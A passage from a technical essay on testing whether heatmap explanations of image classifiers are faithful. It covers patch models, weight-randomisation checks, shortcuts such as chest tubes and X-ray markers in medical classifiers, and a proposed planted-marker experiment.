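We can predict the result for several popular methods without an experiment. BagNet ends in an average and a linear classifier, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM reproduces the positive part of BagNet's map. But Grad-CAM highlights disconnected cells in DiFull and unused pixels in the restricted VGG-16, where the gradient varies with position.

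Integrated Gradients would also do well on a patch model. Its pixel values add up to the difference between the score of the image and that of a black image. In MedicalPatchNet, the values within tile $i$ must therefore add up to

$$\frac{f(x_i) - f(\text{black})}{64}$$

This is the tile's true contribution minus the contribution of a black tile. The method passes the test for whole tiles, regardless of how it handles the pixels inside them.

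Patch models are an easy case because distant regions do not interact. Suppose another network adds 4 points to the class "bike" only if a photograph shows both a wheel and a saddle. Covering either one removes all 4 points, so a map made by covering one region at a time assigns 4 points to each, or 8 in total, when the two together added only 4. A BagNet cannot combine distant parts, so comparing maps on it would never reveal this error. Such interactions are strongest in deep, accurate networks, which most need a post hoc method. There is good reason to reject a method that fails on a BagNet, but one that passes may still do badly on a ResNet-152.

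### Scrambling the weights

A further test keeps the image the same but replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. If a map explains what the network has learned, the map should change. An edge detector's output can look like a sensible explanation because it traces the object, but it fails this test because it does not depend on the network.

Jeanneret and colleagues applied the test to the Hindered Transformer (HiT), following a procedure by Adebayo and colleagues. They randomised the final classifier first, then worked back through the layers, comparing the map with the original after each step. They measured similarity using the absolute values of the Pearson and rank correlations. Both fell below 0.5 when the classifier was randomised, and the rank correlation fell further. They then stayed roughly level as more layers were randomised.

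The early drop makes sense because HiT computes its map by applying the classifier to each patch's total. The plateau could appear even if every part of the map depended on the weights. Absolute correlations cannot cancel out when averaged, so even pairs of unrelated maps with 49 independent values each have an average absolute correlation of about 0.11. Random networks also respond more strongly to some parts of an image than to others, so their maps can share some structure with the original.

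The low similarity is not enough to conclude that the model uses the highlighted regions, although Jeanneret and colleagues take it as a sign of this. If every faithful map were shifted 50 pixels to the right, the shifted maps would be wrong, but scrambling the weights would change them just as much as the originals. Grad-CAM is a real example of a method that passes Adebayo's test, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note, but still highlights pixels that cannot affect the output.

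A faithful map must depend on the network's weights, but maps from trained and random weights can correlate highly even when both are faithful. On an image with only black and white patches, for example, each patch network gives one score to every black patch and another to every white patch, so the absolute correlation between the two maps is 1. The test needs images varied enough for different weights to produce different rankings.

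### Shortcuts in real classifiers

The most practical use of a heatmap is finding shortcuts that a classifier has learned. Wienholt and colleagues show a chest X-ray that their classifiers misclassified as pneumothorax. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by draining the air around the lung through a chest tube, so a tube predicts the label even after the air is gone. MedicalPatchNet's map and three post hoc maps of the whole-image network all highlighted the tube, and MedicalPatchNet's map showed the tube's course most clearly.

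The agreement of the four maps is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of them explain the same network, and one of these, Eigen-CAM, does not depend on the class, so it would have highlighted the tube for any finding. MedicalPatchNet's map is better evidence because the bright tiles did raise the pneumothorax score. But these tiles also contain lung and ribs, so confirming that the tube was the cause would require editing it out and scoring the tiles again.

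The tube also casts doubt on the raw map's high hit rate for pneumothorax in the comparison with radiologists' outlines. A chest tube usually ends in the space where the air collects, so a map that highlights tubes could hit the outlined region in some images even if the model had not detected the air.

In two of the six skin images that Radhakrishnan and colleagues show, Grad-CAM highlights green and blue bandages as signs of malignancy, although both lesions are benign. They attribute this to the network being free to classify from a single feature. But the map may be wrong. The network is a VGG-11, whose final layers can treat each position differently, and Grad-CAM made errors when Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested it on a network of this type. Replacing the bandages with ordinary skin and running the network again would show whether they had raised the malignancy score.

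Published networks have also relied on the L and R markers on X-rays. Wienholt and colleagues cite a pneumonia network by Zech and colleagues that sometimes used these markers, and work by DeGrave and colleagues, who found that some COVID-19 networks used the markers or bright areas at the image border. A marker could predict disease if, for example, hospitals with sicker patients use a different style of letter. Wienholt and colleagues deliberately kept the tiles at the edge of the X-ray, where such features usually lie. Masking the edges would have prevented the model from using these shortcuts, but someone would have had to suspect them beforehand.

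### Shortcuts that a patch map does not reveal

The even tint that one manufacturer's image processing adds to a map can be hard to see. Suppose the processing raises every tile's logit by 0.5. An X-ray's average logit might then rise from −1 to −0.5, and its probability from 0.27 to 0.38. On a colour scale from −6 to 6, this difference is barely visible. If the software stretches the colours separately for each image, the tint disappears.

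Comparing the average logits of X-rays from different machines could reveal the offset, but the machines may serve different patients. Applying the processing to existing X-rays and scoring them again avoids this problem because only the processing changes.

Local shortcuts can also escape notice. A letter on a dark background is easy to spot when it is red on the map, but a chest tube lies where a radiologist expects to find disease. Someone who does not suspect a shortcut may take red tiles over the tube for correct evidence of pneumothorax.

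### A planted-marker test

Planting a shortcut in the training images would test both the heatmap and the people who read it. One network could train on X-rays where a small letter appears in a randomly chosen corner of 90% of the images with a certain finding and 10% of those without it. A second would train on X-rays where the letter is equally common in both groups. For a third, the shortcut would be a slight change in contrast over the whole image instead of a letter.

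Each test X-ray would come in two versions, with and without the planted feature. The difference between their logits measures how much the network relies on it, independently of any heatmap. If the letter is unrelated to the other evidence within each group, a network that weighs it correctly should change its logit by

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 4.4$$

The heatmaps should then look like this:

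| Planted feature | Expected change in logit | Faithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Letter that predicts the finding | Up to about 4.4 | Strong evidence at the letter |
| Letter equally common in both groups | About 0 | No added evidence at the letter |
| Contrast that predicts the finding | Clearly above 0 | A small change almost everywhere |

If a map highlights the letter in the second network, it is responding to something conspicuous in the image, not to evidence the network used. If the logit did change in the first network but the map leaves the letter dark, the map has missed a shortcut.

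The test needs the measured change in output because a patch model may use the letter less than a whole-image network does. MedicalPatchNet averages logits across tiles, so a letter inside one tile would have to raise that tile's logit by about 280 to change the image's logit by 4.4. PatchNet averages probabilities, which limits the letter's effect much more. With 21-pixel patches on its skin images, a letter 10 pixels wide touches at most 900 of the 49,152 patches, so it can change the image's probability by no more than 1.8 percentage points. Post hoc methods should therefore be compared on the same network, and different networks should be compared by how much they rely on the letter.

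For the human part, radiologists would receive maps from all three networks and describe what each network relies on. Only half of them would know that some networks use a shortcut. If both groups name the letter equally often, the maps can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. If only the informed group names it, the maps are useful mainly for checking a suspicion. Moving the letter from the corner onto the lung would show whether a shortcut is harder to recognise when it lies where disease is expected, as the chest tube does. Neither group is likely to identify the contrast change from the maps alone.
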